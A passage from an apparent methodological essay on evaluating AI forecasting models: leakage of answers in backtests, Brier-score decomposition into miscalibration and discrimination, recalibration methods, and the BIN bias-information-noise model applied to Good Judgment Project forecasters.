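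A frozen archive is a stronger remedy because nobody can edit it afterwards. In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) built one from 18 million Reddit posts and comments, each with its exact creation time, and let models search only those written before the forecast date. The search ranks posts with a 2025 language model, though, so hindsight could still affect their order.

### Questions that give away their answers

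The choice of questions can also leak answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a backtest run in 2025 could include the question only if she had already died, making the answer no. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers this way.

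The same thing can happen with our bills. Suppose each bill has until 2030 to pass, and in 2026 an evaluator collects all the questions that have resolved. The set will include the bills that passed but leave out most of the others, which are still pending. A model that answers 95% every time will be 75 points above the historical base rate and almost always right, even with no information about any particular bill. To prevent this, the evaluator should keep only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

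Questions written from news stories have a similar flaw, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. One such question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody would ask that in advance, so the detail suggests that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on questions from this set without giving it any news. It got over 80% of the yes/no questions right, where guessing would have got 50%. It got 55% on Metaculus questions. Running a weak model like this takes little compute and can check any new set of questions for the same flaw.

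*Hindcast* has a selection problem too, despite its careful archive. Ye and colleagues kept only markets for which the archive contained strong evidence for the side that won. That excludes surprises, so a model that follows whatever most posts suggest will do better than in real use. They also balanced the set between yes and no, although 83% of the original markets resolved no. The historical yes-rate of 17% would therefore be a very poor reference forecast for these 216 questions.

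### Tests for leakage

High accuracy doesn't prove leakage. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) points out that people use language models to forecast because they expect the models to forecast well. A test for leakage therefore has to look for something that leakage would cause but skill would not.

**Scores before and after the cutoff.** If a model's scores suddenly get worse on questions from after its training data ends, it was probably remembering the earlier answers, provided the later questions weren't harder. Li and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered the period, scored 0.136 (lower is better), and GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions too recent for both models, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1.

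This test can miss small leaks. In the example with 100 bills, leakage improved the score by 0.016. The evaluator would need about 1,800 questions on each side of the cutoff for a difference that size to be twice its standard error. Leakage may also decline gradually as the cutoff approaches. Crane and colleagues found that the errors in an older Claude model's memory of economic statistics roughly doubled over the year before its cutoff, probably because people keep writing about events long after they happen. So questions from just before the cutoff may leak less than older ones.

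One check is to ask the model for the answer directly. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives a model only a company's name, its stock ticker and a date, and measures how well it seems to know the outcome. If the model's forecasts are more accurate where this recall is stronger, they are probably contaminated. For Llama 3.3, this link disappeared for dates after its training data ended. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) builds an investment portfolio purely from what a model remembers of currency returns and uses it as a benchmark for the model's forecasts. Both methods can miss memories that a short question doesn't bring out.

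In *Fake Date Tests* (2026), Eliseev and Seleznev, two economists at the Bank of Russia, gave three models the US interest rate, growth and inflation from a real date, such as May 2005, and asked for a forecast one year ahead. They told the models to use nothing else they knew from after May 2002. Then they repeated the request with the same numbers but dated it February 2030. A model that followed the instruction should give similar forecasts both times. The economists collected 100 forecasts of each kind for 80 dates. All three models failed, with especially large differences around the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

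A model can fail the test without knowing the outcome. With the figures from November 2008, the models forecast lower growth for the real date because they recognised a recession. Some referred to financial stress between 2005 and 2008, which broke the instruction, but any forecaster in November 2008 would have known about it. A second version of the test moves the cutoff up to the forecast date, so using this background is allowed. In that version, one model explained an August 2008 inflation forecast by the collapse in oil prices later that year, which is clear leakage. Models can also react to the date itself, although Eliseev and Seleznev found that this effect was usually much smaller. A model can also pass despite leakage if it uses the same later knowledge in both forecasts.

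Crane and colleagues at the US Federal Reserve tested whether later data had affected the Claude model's recall of earlier economic growth. Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of growth and revise it later. When asked for the first estimate, the model gave something closer to a mixture, roughly two thirds first estimate and one third revised figure. Its recall of one quarter's growth also seemed to be influenced by growth in the next. Since 1990, excluding 2020, the recalled figure was about 0.16 percentage points higher for each percentage point by which the next quarter's growth beat professional forecasts, even though the researchers had told the model to ignore later data. They found this link only after controlling for recent growth and forecasters' expectations, and they call it preliminary.

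They also asked the model which monthly statistics were already out on each day of a 60-week period. On 20% of days, for at least one of thirteen statistics, most of its answers named a figure that had not yet been published. A model that makes this mistake can't reliably limit itself to what was known on a past date, but we can't tell from the test which forecasts this affected.

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits a model's explanation into claims, dates each one and estimates how much it influenced the forecast. This can catch open use of later facts, but it misses knowledge the model uses without mentioning it, which seems to be common. In Li and colleagues' tests, almost 99% of the explanations from models trained to reason at length contained no forbidden facts, yet those models had a larger gap between old and new questions than the other models.

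The cleanest way to make sure the model did not already have the answer is to record its forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. Alur and colleagues did this for a week in August 2025. On the 64 markets that closed soon afterwards, their system scored 0.100 and the market price scored 0.111, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also compared forecasts with current prices on 1,750 markets that were still open, but that method counts every departure from the price as an error, even when the departure is justified.

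Registration rules out leaked outcomes but not luck, especially when many outcomes depend on one event. Paleka and colleagues imagine a series of coin flips in which all the coins have the same chance of heads, either two thirds or one third, set by a single hidden toss. Someone who always forecasts two thirds will beat the honest forecast of 50% half the time, however many flips there are. Similarly, a model that treats one side's election victory as certain can score well on a year of political questions if that side wins. The evaluator should therefore register forecasts over several separate periods and publish all of them, including the unsuccessful ones.

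### Where legitimate knowledge ends

Information is legitimate if someone could have had it when the forecast was due, even if very few people did. A forecast can use news from an hour before the deadline, but not a growth figure that was revised later, even for an earlier quarter, because forecasters at the time had only the first estimate. Hindsight about how the world works is harder to judge. If a model gives a pandemic more weight in a forecast dated 2019 because its training data covers 2020, the forecast uses later information even if the model has memorized no specific outcome.

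Inside information counts as valid private knowledge, as when a clerk bases a forecast on the party leader's private count of votes for our bill. Whether the law or the rules of a contest allow such a forecast is a separate question. The evaluator may still want to score these forecasts separately, since they are weak evidence of how the forecaster would do without the count. If the committee votes in secret on Monday, the forecast is due on Tuesday and the result comes out on Wednesday, the clerk could have known the result on Tuesday, but a model that learned it from Wednesday's newspaper is using leaked information.

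A market price in the prompt is legitimate if it dates from no later than the forecast, but it changes what a good score means. On one set of market questions, giving Alur and colleagues' model the price improved its score without search from 0.116 to 0.103, but the price alone scored 0.096, so the model would have done better by copying it. Prices and other human forecasts can also reach a model through searches or training text, so leaving them out of the prompt doesn't show that a forecast is independent. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving models the price and measuring how much they improve on it. If the market puts our bill at 60% and a model given the price forecasts 62%, the forecast is 42 points above the base rate, but the model contributed at most 2 of those points.

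## Scoring the forecasts and splitting the score

An evaluator who has chosen a reference forecast and ruled out leaked answers can check whether the model's departures from the reference improved its forecasts. Comparing Brier scores over many questions helps, but a single score combines how much information the model had with how well its probabilities reflected that information, so a model with a good deal of information can still score worse than the base rate.

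### When a departure pays

Let b be the base rate, p the model's forecast, and q the true chance given the model's information, meaning the share of events that happen among all cases that look the same to the model. The expected Brier score of the forecast is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term comes from chance, and the second is the penalty for missing q. The base rate has the same expected score with b in place of p, so the chance term cancels when we subtract:

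Expected gain over the base rate = (q − b)² − (p − q)²

Whichever number is closer to the true chance, q, has the better expected score. For our bill, a forecast of 70% beats the 20% base rate if q is above 45%, halfway between them.

We can also write the gain as d(2e − d), where d = p − b is the stated departure from the base rate and e = q − b is the departure the model's information justified. The gain is largest, at e², when the two departures are equal, and falls to zero when the stated departure is twice the justified one. The base rate scores better if the stated departure is larger than that or in the wrong direction.

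Suppose the base rate is 20% and the model's information justifies a forecast of 40%. Forecasting 40% gains 0.04 over forecasting the base rate. Forecasting 30% or 50% still gains 0.03, but 60% gains nothing and 70% loses 0.05. So if a model gives 70% to each of 50 bills and 20 of them pass, it scores worse than someone who answered 20% every time, even though it had real evidence.

The twofold limit is specific to the Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of 70% breaks even with one of 20% when the true chance is 44%, close to the Brier score's 45%. But a forecast of 99% breaks even with 20% at 73%, compared with just under 60% for the Brier score, because the logarithmic score penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong more heavily.

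### What more information should do

Extra information doesn't worsen the expected score of a forecaster who uses it perfectly. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The Role of the Information Set for Forecasting*, proved this for two ideal forecasters, each of whom reports the true probability given their own information. If one has all the information the other has and possibly more, their expected score under any strictly proper scoring rule is at least as good as the other's, and the two are equal only if the extra information never changes the forecast.

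For the Brier score, this follows from the gain formula with the less-informed forecast in place of b. The better-informed forecaster is ideal, so p equals q and the penalty term disappears. The gain is then the squared difference between the two forecasts, which can't be negative. A calibrated model whose forecasts are all 20 percentage points from the base rate therefore gains 0.04 on average.

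The theorem is about expected scores, so the better-informed forecaster can still score worse on a particular set of questions. It also doesn't rank two forecasters who each know something the other doesn't, such as a clerk with the party leader's private vote count and a historian who has studied every similar bill.

If a model knows the base rate and still scores worse over enough questions than it would by always forecasting that rate, it must be using its information badly, though it may still have some. A model that sees only the questions may not know the base rate, so it can also score worse by guessing that rate wrongly.

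### Three models and one base rate

To separate knowledge from misuse, we can group the questions by forecast and compare the stated probability with the observed rate in each group. If group k contains n_k of the n questions, with forecast p_k and observed rate r_k, and the overall rate is r, then:

Miscalibration = Σ (n_k/n)(p_k − r_k)²

Discrimination = Σ (n_k/n)(r_k − r)²

Uncertainty = r(1 − r)

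Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score of someone who always forecasts the overall rate, so it depends only on the questions. A model beats the overall rate if its discrimination is greater than its miscalibration. Allan Murphy published a version of this split in 1973, and later statisticians extended it to all strictly proper scoring rules.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions, 200 resolve yes. Answering 20% every time gives a Brier score of 0.16. Models A and B each give 60% to 200 questions and 10% to the other 800. Model A's forecasts match the observed rates in both groups. For model B, 20% of the questions in each group resolve yes. Model C gives 90% to 200 questions and 2.5% to the rest, and the observed rates are 50% and 12.5%.

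| Model | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score | Score after perfect recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| A | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.04 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.0225 | 0.16 | 0.1775 | 0.1375 |

All three models' forecasts average 20%, the base rate, so none is too high or too low overall. A and B depart from the base rate in the same way, and only the outcomes show that A's departures reflect private knowledge and B's are errors. B and C both score worse than the base rate. B's forecasts don't separate likely events from unlikely ones, so the best correction is to replace them all with 20%. C's forecasts do, but they exaggerate the difference. Changing its 90% forecasts to 50% and its 2.5% forecasts to 12.5% would make it score clearly better than the base rate.

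Real forecasts take many different values, so the evaluator has to group similar ones. In small groups, observed rates vary by chance, which makes both miscalibration and discrimination look larger. With ten groups, 100 questions and a 20% base rate, a forecaster with no knowledge will show discrimination of about 0.015 on average. Discrimination also doesn't measure direction. A model that gave 10% to the likely events and 60% to the unlikely ones would discriminate as well as A, so the evaluator should check that observed rates rise with the forecasts.

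Splitting the score also exposes a bias toward low probabilities that can look like skill. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) tested PaLM 2, an early Google model, on questions from a prediction market for Google employees. Most of the questions resolved no, so the model's tendency to call events unlikely improved its score without showing any ability to forecast. To correct for this, the researchers separately scored the events that happened and those that didn't, then averaged the two scores.

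That removes the advantage of low answers, but the resulting score isn't proper. With a 20% base rate, a forecaster would do best to report 50% for an event they think has a 20% chance, and 86% for one they think has a 60% chance. Splitting the ordinary Brier score avoids this problem. A model that answers 5% every time has no discrimination, no matter how many questions resolve no.

### The share of the departure that was earned

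Economists often test calibration with a regression that Mincer and Zarnowitz introduced in 1969. As Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, explain, the evaluator fits a straight line to the outcomes:

Outcome = α + β × forecast + error

If the forecasts are calibrated, the intercept α is 0 and the slope β is 1. The test is whether the fitted line differs from this by more than chance. Model A has a slope of 1, while Model B has a slope of 0 because the events are equally common whatever it forecasts.

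Model C's two forecasts are 87.5 points apart, and the observed rates are 37.5 points apart, so its slope is 37.5/87.5, or 3/7. When C's forecast was 70 points above the base rate, the observed rate was 30 points above it, and when the forecast was 17.5 points below, the observed rate was 7.5 points below. The slope is the share of the departure from the base rate that was justified, here about 43%.

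The slope also shows whether the model beats the overall rate. If V is the variance of the forecasts and the relationship is a straight line:

Gain over the overall rate = V(2β − 1) − (average forecast − overall rate)²

A model can therefore score worse than the base rate in two ways. First, its slope may be below one half, which means its departures are more than twice as large as they should be. This happened to model C, whose V is 0.1225, so its gain is 0.1225 × (6/7 − 1), or −0.0175. Second, its average forecast may be too high or too low, which reduces the gain by the square of the offset. An offset of 5 points reduces the gain by only 0.0025, but one of 20 points reduces it by 0.04, as much as model A gained from all its knowledge.

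A slope is an average, so a value near 1 can hide overstatement on one type of question and understatement on another. A slope below 1 could mean that the model overreacted to evidence or that its forecasts contain noise, and further tests are needed to tell which.

### How many questions it takes

Model A's gain of 0.04 looks large, but it varies a lot from question to question. On a 60% forecast, A gains 0.48 over the base rate if the event happens and loses 0.32 if it doesn't. On a 10% forecast, it gains 0.03 if the event doesn't happen and loses 0.17 if it does. The standard deviation across all questions is 0.193. The number of independent questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gain, with the usual 5% significance level, is:

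n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.193² / 0.04² ≈ 180

When departures are smaller, the gain takes many more questions to detect. If the base rate is 20% and a calibrated model forecasts 30% on half the questions and 10% on the other half, it gains 0.01, which takes about 470 questions to detect. With departures of 5 points, it takes about 2,000.

It would take about 2,800 questions to show that C scores worse than the base rate, because the difference is small and C's extreme forecasts make the scores vary widely. It would take only about 80 to show that C's slope is above 0, and about 45 to show that it is below 1. An evaluator with 100 questions could therefore be fairly sure that C has real knowledge and overstates it, but not whether C scores better or worse than the base rate.

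All these figures assume the questions are independent. Suppose instead that the questions come in groups of 20, each group depends on a single election, and the model's gains within a group have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the average gain is then 4.8 times as large, and detecting A's gain takes about 870 questions instead of 180.

### Better forecasts that fail the calibration test

A calibration test can reject the better of two forecasts. Dimitriadis and Puke compared two models' daily forecasts of how much the price of a contract on the S&P 500 stock index would vary, from 2008 to the end of 2021. The first model used price movements within each day, and the second was a standard model without that information. The first scored better, with 1.775 against 2.522 (lower is better, but this is not the Brier scale). Yet it clearly failed the Mincer and Zarnowitz calibration test,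 with a p-value of 0.001, while the second passed with a p-value of 0.991.

The split explains why. Miscalibration worsened the first model's score by 0.034, but its discrimination was better by 0.78, more than twenty times as much. The test measures how sure we can be that a forecast is miscalibrated, not how much the miscalibration matters, so with enough data even a forecast with a trivial flaw will fail.

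Dimitriadis and Puke found the same pattern in forecasts of value at risk, here the loss that a bank should exceed on only 1% of days. The crudest of three methods, which estimated this loss from the past 250 trading days, had the worst score but was the only one to pass the test. Bank regulators rely heavily on tests of this kind, so they could reject the most informative forecasts and accept ones that react slowly to a crisis. The simplest of these tests counts how often losses exceed the forecast. Holzmann and Eulert note that a method based on recent prices and one based only on long-run frequencies can both pass it, although the first uses much more information.

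Dimitriadis and Puke provide a standard way to tell whether two forecasters differ in calibration or discrimination by more than chance, which evaluators lacked until recently. They recalibrate each forecaster's forecasts with the regression line and rescore them. Miscalibration is how much recalibration improves the score, and discrimination is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than a constant forecast. Neither estimate can be negative, because the line can always leave the forecasts unchanged or replace them all with a constant. A straight line has only two numbers to fit, so it follows chance variation less closely than more flexible methods do.

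Testing whether two forecasters differ is harder because the estimates behave differently when the true value is zero. An estimate that can't go below zero will usually be a little above it, even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Dimitriadis and Puke therefore use a rule: they conclude that two forecasters differ in miscalibration only if the difference is significant and at least one is clearly miscalibrated. They treat discrimination the same way. Their method allows for outcomes that are related over time, and it errs on the side of finding no difference.

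In simulations where the forecasters differed in only one component, these tests detected the difference more often than a test of the total scores. In real data, professional forecasters of US inflation scored slightly better than ordinary consumers over 154 quarters, but studies usually can't rule out chance as the explanation. When Dimitriadis and Puke split the scores, they found that the two groups were similarly calibrated but the professionals were significantly better at discrimination. If the total scores of a model and its reference are too close to show which is better, an evaluator should still compare the components.

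### What question-only tests have found

In September 2026, Li and colleagues described Resolved Market Forecasting, a set of 3,000 Polymarket questions that models answered without search. On questions from mid-2025 onwards, the four Claude models had Brier scores 0.024 to 0.033 lower than a forecast of the overall yes-rate for every question, an improvement of 11% to 15%. Of two smaller Qwen models from 2024, one matched the yes-rate forecast within the margin of error, and the other scored clearly worse.

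The researchers split the score for Claude Opus into miscalibration of 0.012, discrimination of 0.034 and uncertainty of 0.215. Opus therefore had some knowledge, but miscalibration offset about a third of its value. Perfect recalibration would have improved the score from 0.193 to 0.181. Both discrimination (0.048) and miscalibration (0.023) were higher on questions that resolved by the end of 2024, which the model could have read about in training.

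Leakage may have affected some of the later questions too. Sonnet 4.6 has a stated training cutoff of January 2026, and about 480 of the 1,152 later questions it answered had resolved before then. Its gain of 0.028 was smaller than those of two of the other three Claude models, so any effect was probably small.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) reached a more negative conclusion. It tested five models on KalshiBench, 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that resolved in October and November 2025. Of these, 40% resolved yes, so answering 40% every time gets a Brier score of 0.24. Only Claude Opus 4.5 did better, with 0.227. The other four models scored between 0.339 and 0.433, and Nel concluded that they were badly overconfident and that extended reasoning made calibration worse.

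Most of that result is probably a scoring error. The prompt asked for a yes or no answer and then for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". A model that answered "no" and was 95% sure of it should have written 5. Many apparently wrote 95, which then counted as a 95% chance of yes. Nel's own tables show the mismatch:

| Model | Brier score | Answers of "no" | Forecasts below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
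| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.227 | 191 | 177 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.339 | 204 | 42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.346 | 228 | 117 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.347 | 211 | 70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.433 | 231 | 1 |

GPT-5.2, which had the worst score, answered "no" 231 times but gave only one probability below 50%. When its stated figure was above 90%, the event happened 34% of the time, but its yes or no answer was right about 72% of the time. Many of those figures must therefore have expressed confidence in "no", not the probability of the event. The model was still overconfident, but far less than you would conclude from its score. The figures for the other three models are unreliable for the same reason, so we can't conclude from the study that reasoning harms calibration.

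Claude's answers and probabilities mostly agree, so its result is usable. Its gain over the base rate, about 0.014, is roughly one standard error and could easily be chance. The slope, calculated from the average forecast and observed rate that Nel reports for each group, is about 0.6, with a standard error of 0.1. This shows that Claude had real knowledge, which the comparison of total scores couldn't show, but that its departures from the base rate should have been only about 60% as large. Its average forecast was also about 4 points too high, which had very little effect on its score.

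Question-only tests are weak evidence about systems that can search. A model given only the name of our bill must rely on what it learned about the legislature in training, while one that can search may find this week's pledges. The information theorem implies that the extra material could only help an ideal forecaster. A real one could discriminate better but also overreact to what it reads, so both components of the score have to be measured again. Li and colleagues list the lack of search as a limitation of their study.

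The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, described in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, gives some idea of what search and data tools can add. It searches the web in several steps and keeps a running summary of the evidence along with a probability. On 200 questions about whether figures such as prices or temperatures would rise, it had a Brier score of about 0.139, compared with 0.174 for forecasts using the base rate for each source and type of question.

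That is a 20% improvement over a demanding reference, too large to be due to chance. But the system also had statistical tools, and for one source it used a statistical model instead of the language model, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from search. On stock prices, no method, including this system, did better than chance.

### Recalibrating the forecasts

If a model resembles C, an evaluator can keep the information in its forecasts and correct the exaggeration. The simplest rule is to multiply each departure from the base rate by the slope. With a slope of 3/7, a 70% forecast for our bill would become the 20% base rate plus 3/7 of 50 points, or about 41%. For model B, whose slope is 0, the rule returns the base rate, because recalibration can't add information that the forecasts don't contain.

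Most researchers recalibrate forecasts on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the odds), which keeps the corrected values between 0% and 100%. The usual method, Platt scaling, fits an intercept and a slope on this scale. Isotonic regression is more flexible and allows any relationship in which a higher forecast never gets a lower corrected value.

The evaluator has to fit the rule on one set of questions and test it on another, or it will seem better than it is. Fitting also adds error. Estimating two numbers from n independent outcomes adds roughly 2u/n to the Brier score on new questions, where u is the uncertainty. This is negligible with 1,000 outcomes, but with 20 outcomes and a 20% base rate it is 0.016. Fitting the rule would still help C, whose miscalibration is 0.04, but it would hurt a model that was already nearly calibrated.

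Zając and Dyrek (2026), in *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?*, found a simple flaw and a case where fitting made things worse. Every Friday from January 2025, they gave the week's headlines to Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of text, and asked whether the Nasdaq-100 stock index would be lower four weeks later. Over 87 weeks, Jev's forecasts averaged 48%, but the index fell about 38% of the time. Jev showed this offset but no discrimination, since its forecasts stayed between 45% and 54% and were no higher before declines than before rises.

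Jev scored 0.247, worse than the historical base rate's 0.235. The 10-point offset explains most of that 0.012 difference, since its square is about 0.01.

To correct it, Zając and Dyrek subtracted the average log odds of Jev's forecasts so far from each forecast's log odds, then added the log odds of the historical rate. For a model that typically gives bills a 35% chance when 20% pass, this correction would turn a 70% forecast into 52%. The correction uses no outcomes from the test period. The average gap between Jev's forecasts and the observed frequencies fell from 10 points to 1.5, and Jev's Brier score improved to 0.236, level with the base rate. Platt scaling and isotonic regression, fitted to between 26 and 87 overlapping outcomes, produced forecasts worse than the base rate.

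The evidence for the offset is weaker than it looks, because the four-week periods following the 87 weeks overlap, and only about 22 of them are separate. With so few, a 10-point difference is about one standard error. However, a second question also supports the offset. Jev gave an average probability of 24% to a fall of more than 10%. Historically, such a fall has followed about 4% of weeks, and it followed only 2 of these 87. A model whose probabilities on unfamiliar questions are too close to 50% would produce both results.

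Shifting forecasts to match the historical rate assumes that the rate still holds. If an election had doubled the share of bills that pass and the model's forecasts reflected this, the shift would remove that correct adjustment along with any overall bias. An evaluator who suspects such a change should wait for outcomes, or at least report the score with and without the shift.

Tilts can also differ between types of question. The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on questions about economic data from one statistical database. Its recalibration therefore uses one slope for all questions and a separate offset for each of nine question sources, with a penalty that keeps the offsets small where there is little data. An offset can correct forecasts that are generally too high or too low for one source, but it can't correct forecasts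 that are too extreme in both directions, because that source would need its own lower slope.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports no clear overall gain from recalibration for the system's main model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Preliminary tests with another model, Kimi K2.5, showed small gains, which were larger when the system didn't see the crowd's forecast. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the recalibration for one forecast could use outcomes of the same question at other dates.

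## Separating bias, information and noise

In the last section, Model C gave 90% to events that happened 50% of the time and 2.5% to events that happened 12.5% of the time. Splitting the score showed that C's forecasts contained some information but were too extreme. It didn't show why, and two very different forecasters could have produced those figures.

The first forecaster overreacts to its evidence, which correctly sorts the questions into those with a 50% chance and those with a 12.5% chance but is much weaker than the forecaster assumes. The second has far better evidence but mixes in irrelevant material. Its evidence could separate 200 events with a 90% chance from 800 with a 2.5% chance, but on any one attempt it gives 90% to only 54% of the likely events and also to 11% of the unlikely ones. Both forecasters have exactly the same miscalibration, discrimination and Brier score as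 C.

A general bias towards high or low forecasts can produce the same miscalibration, but it would also shift the average forecast, and both versions of C have the right average. Shrinking C's forecasts towards the base rate is right for the version that overreacts, but for the muddled version it would discard most of what the evidence could show.

### Two coin tosses

In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) proposed the BIN model, which separates the sources of error. They introduce it with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads, which has a base rate of 25%.

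One forecaster sees the first toss and says 50% after heads and 0% after tails. Another mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one, and so makes the same two forecasts at random. A third sees the first toss and an unrelated one, can't tell them apart, and believes both count. This forecaster says 100% after two heads and 0% otherwise.

All three average 25%, but they differ in how much their forecasts vary and in how much of that variation is related to the outcome. The variance is the average squared difference between each forecast and the mean forecast. The covariance is the average product of each forecast's difference from the mean forecast and its outcome's difference from the mean outcome.

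| What the forecaster sees | Forecasts | Variance | Covariance with outcome | Excess variance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| The first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.125 |
| An unrelated toss | 0% or 50% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| The first toss and an unrelated one | 0% or 100% | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

For an ideal forecaster, the variance of the forecasts equals their covariance with the outcomes. This is because an ideal forecast is the expected outcome given some information, so its error is uncorrelated with the forecast. Any variance in excess of the covariance is noise, which is 0.125 for the third forecaster. The last two forecasters have the same Brier score, although one knows nothing about the game and the other has seen half of it.

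With the covariance as information and the excess as noise, the Brier score follows directly:

Gain over the base rate = information − noise − (average forecast − base rate)²

This is the last section's formula for the gain rewritten, since the regression slope is the covariance divided by the variance. The slope is 1/3 for the third forecaster. Both versions of C have information of 0.0525 and noise of 0.07, so this calculation doesn't distinguish them either. Satopää and colleagues count overconfidence as noise and use "bias" only for forecasts that are generally too high or too low. In BIN results, "noise" therefore includes overreaction to real evidence as well as reaction to irrelevant evidence.

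Probabilities are an awkward scale for separating bias from noise. Suppose a forecaster in the same game sees the first toss but wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and so says 0% after tails and 60% after heads. The average forecast is 30%, which is 5 points too high. But the variance of the forecasts is 0.09 and their covariance with the outcome is 0.075, so the difference of 0.015 counts as noise, even though the forecaster has seen nothing irrelevant and is only mistaken about the coin.

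### The full model

BIN therefore uses a scale without limits. For each event, imagine adding up all the evidence that bears on it, past and future, with evidence against it counting as negative. Call the total Z\*. The event happens if Z\* is above zero. The forecaster has a different total, Z, made up of some of that evidence and some irrelevant material. BIN assumes that both totals follow normal distributions (bell curves). It sets the variance of Z\* to 1, and chooses its mean so that Z\* is above zero as often as the event happens. Then:

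Bias = mean of Z − mean of Z\*

Information = covariance of Z and Z\*

Noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z\*

Forecast = Φ(Z / √(1 − information))

Information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means knowing everything that decides the outcome. Φ turns a number into a probability, which is the share of a standard bell curve below that number. The division makes forecasts more extreme as information grows, because less unseen evidence could change the outcome. With a base rate of 20%, the mean of Z\* is −0.84. A forecaster with no information, bias or noise has a Z of −0.84 and forecasts 20%. Adding a bias of 0.4 raises that forecast to 33%.

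Nobody observes Z or Z\*, so we have to estimate bias, information and noise from many forecasts and their outcomes. Roughly, the bias estimate depends on the gap between the average forecast and the base rate, the information estimate on the difference between forecasts for events that happened and events that didn't, and the noise estimate on the remaining spread. Satopää and colleagues start by treating all values of these quantities as equally plausible, then calculate how plausible each combination is given the data. They assume that events are independent and that forecasters in a group are interchangeable. In simulations with 100 questions, their typical error was always below 0.14 and usually below 0.05. The estimates describe a group's average behaviour, so they can't show whether noise produced the 70% forecast for our bill.

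Explaining why one group scores better than another also requires dividing the improvement among the three components, and the result depends on which one we change first. Suppose a forecaster says 0% or 100% at random about events with a 50% base rate, which gives a Brier score of 0.5. If we add perfect information first, the score stays at 0.5 because noise still determines the forecasts, and removing the noise then lowers it to 0. If we remove the noise first, the score drops to 0.25, and adding information then lowers it to 0. Satopää and colleagues average over all possible orders, which here attributes 0.375 of the improvement to noise reduction and 0.125 to information.

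### If forecasters know their own faults

BIN can separate the components only by assuming that forecasters are unaware of their bias and noise and take their own Z at face value. A forecaster who knew about both would correct for them, and the corrected forecasts would look exactly like those of someone with no bias, no noise and less information:

Apparent information = information² / (information + noise)

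If information and noise are both 0.4, the corrected forecasts have information of 0.2 and no noise. The same thing happens in the coin game if the third forecaster learns that one of the two tosses is unrelated, but not which. The right forecasts are then 50% after two heads, 25% after one head and 0% after none. Their variance and covariance are both 0.03125, so they have no noise, but they have only half the information of forecasts made by someone who sees only the first toss.

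Developers often train AI forecasters on proper scores or recalibrate their answers, and both practices encourage such corrections. When they do, a low noise estimate shows only that the final forecasts contain little uncorrected noise. A low information estimate could mean that the model had poor evidence, or that it had good evidence and correctly hedged against its own unreliability. The difference matters to a developer, because averaging several runs could recover information in the second case, but not to an evaluator who only wants to know whether to trust a stated 70%.

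### What improved human forecasters

Satopää and colleagues applied BIN to forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. The questions were about world events, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership. The researchers rephrased them so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, and the answer was "yes" about 19% of the time. They used forecasts from 30 days before each question resolved.

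The project had randomly assigned some people to a tutorial on probability and some to teams that debated their forecasts. Each year it also put the most accurate 2%, the superforecasters, into elite teams. The table shows how much each component reduced the Brier score, as a percentage of BIN's estimate of the comparison group's score.

| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Noise's share of the gain |
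|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, people working alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 89% |
| Training, people in teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 82% |
| Teams against individuals, untrained | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% | 59% |
| Teams against individuals, trained | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% | 45% |
| Superforecasters against trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% | 51% |
| Superforecasters against untrained individuals | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% | 50% |

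Noise reduction was the largest component in every row, even for training, which the project had designed to reduce biases such as base-rate neglect. Superforecasters had nearly twice as much information as untrained individuals (0.60 against 0.32) and just over a quarter of the noise (0.28 against 1.02). Satopää and colleagues concluded that superforecasters succeed more through discipline than through an unusually perceptive reading of the news.

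That conclusion depends on the broad definition of noise. The tutorial warned people against overconfidence, and anyone who stopped overreacting to real news would count as less noisy. The results show that people's forecasts had moved more than their knowledge justified, but not how much of that movement was random. The noise estimate could also include anything that BIN describes badly, as the researchers acknowledge. They tested this in a small experiment where people predicted computer players' behavior in a repeated game. The estimates changed as expected when the researchers showed people more rounds, or added random or one-sided errors to the rounds.

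### Five scoring rules, five mixtures

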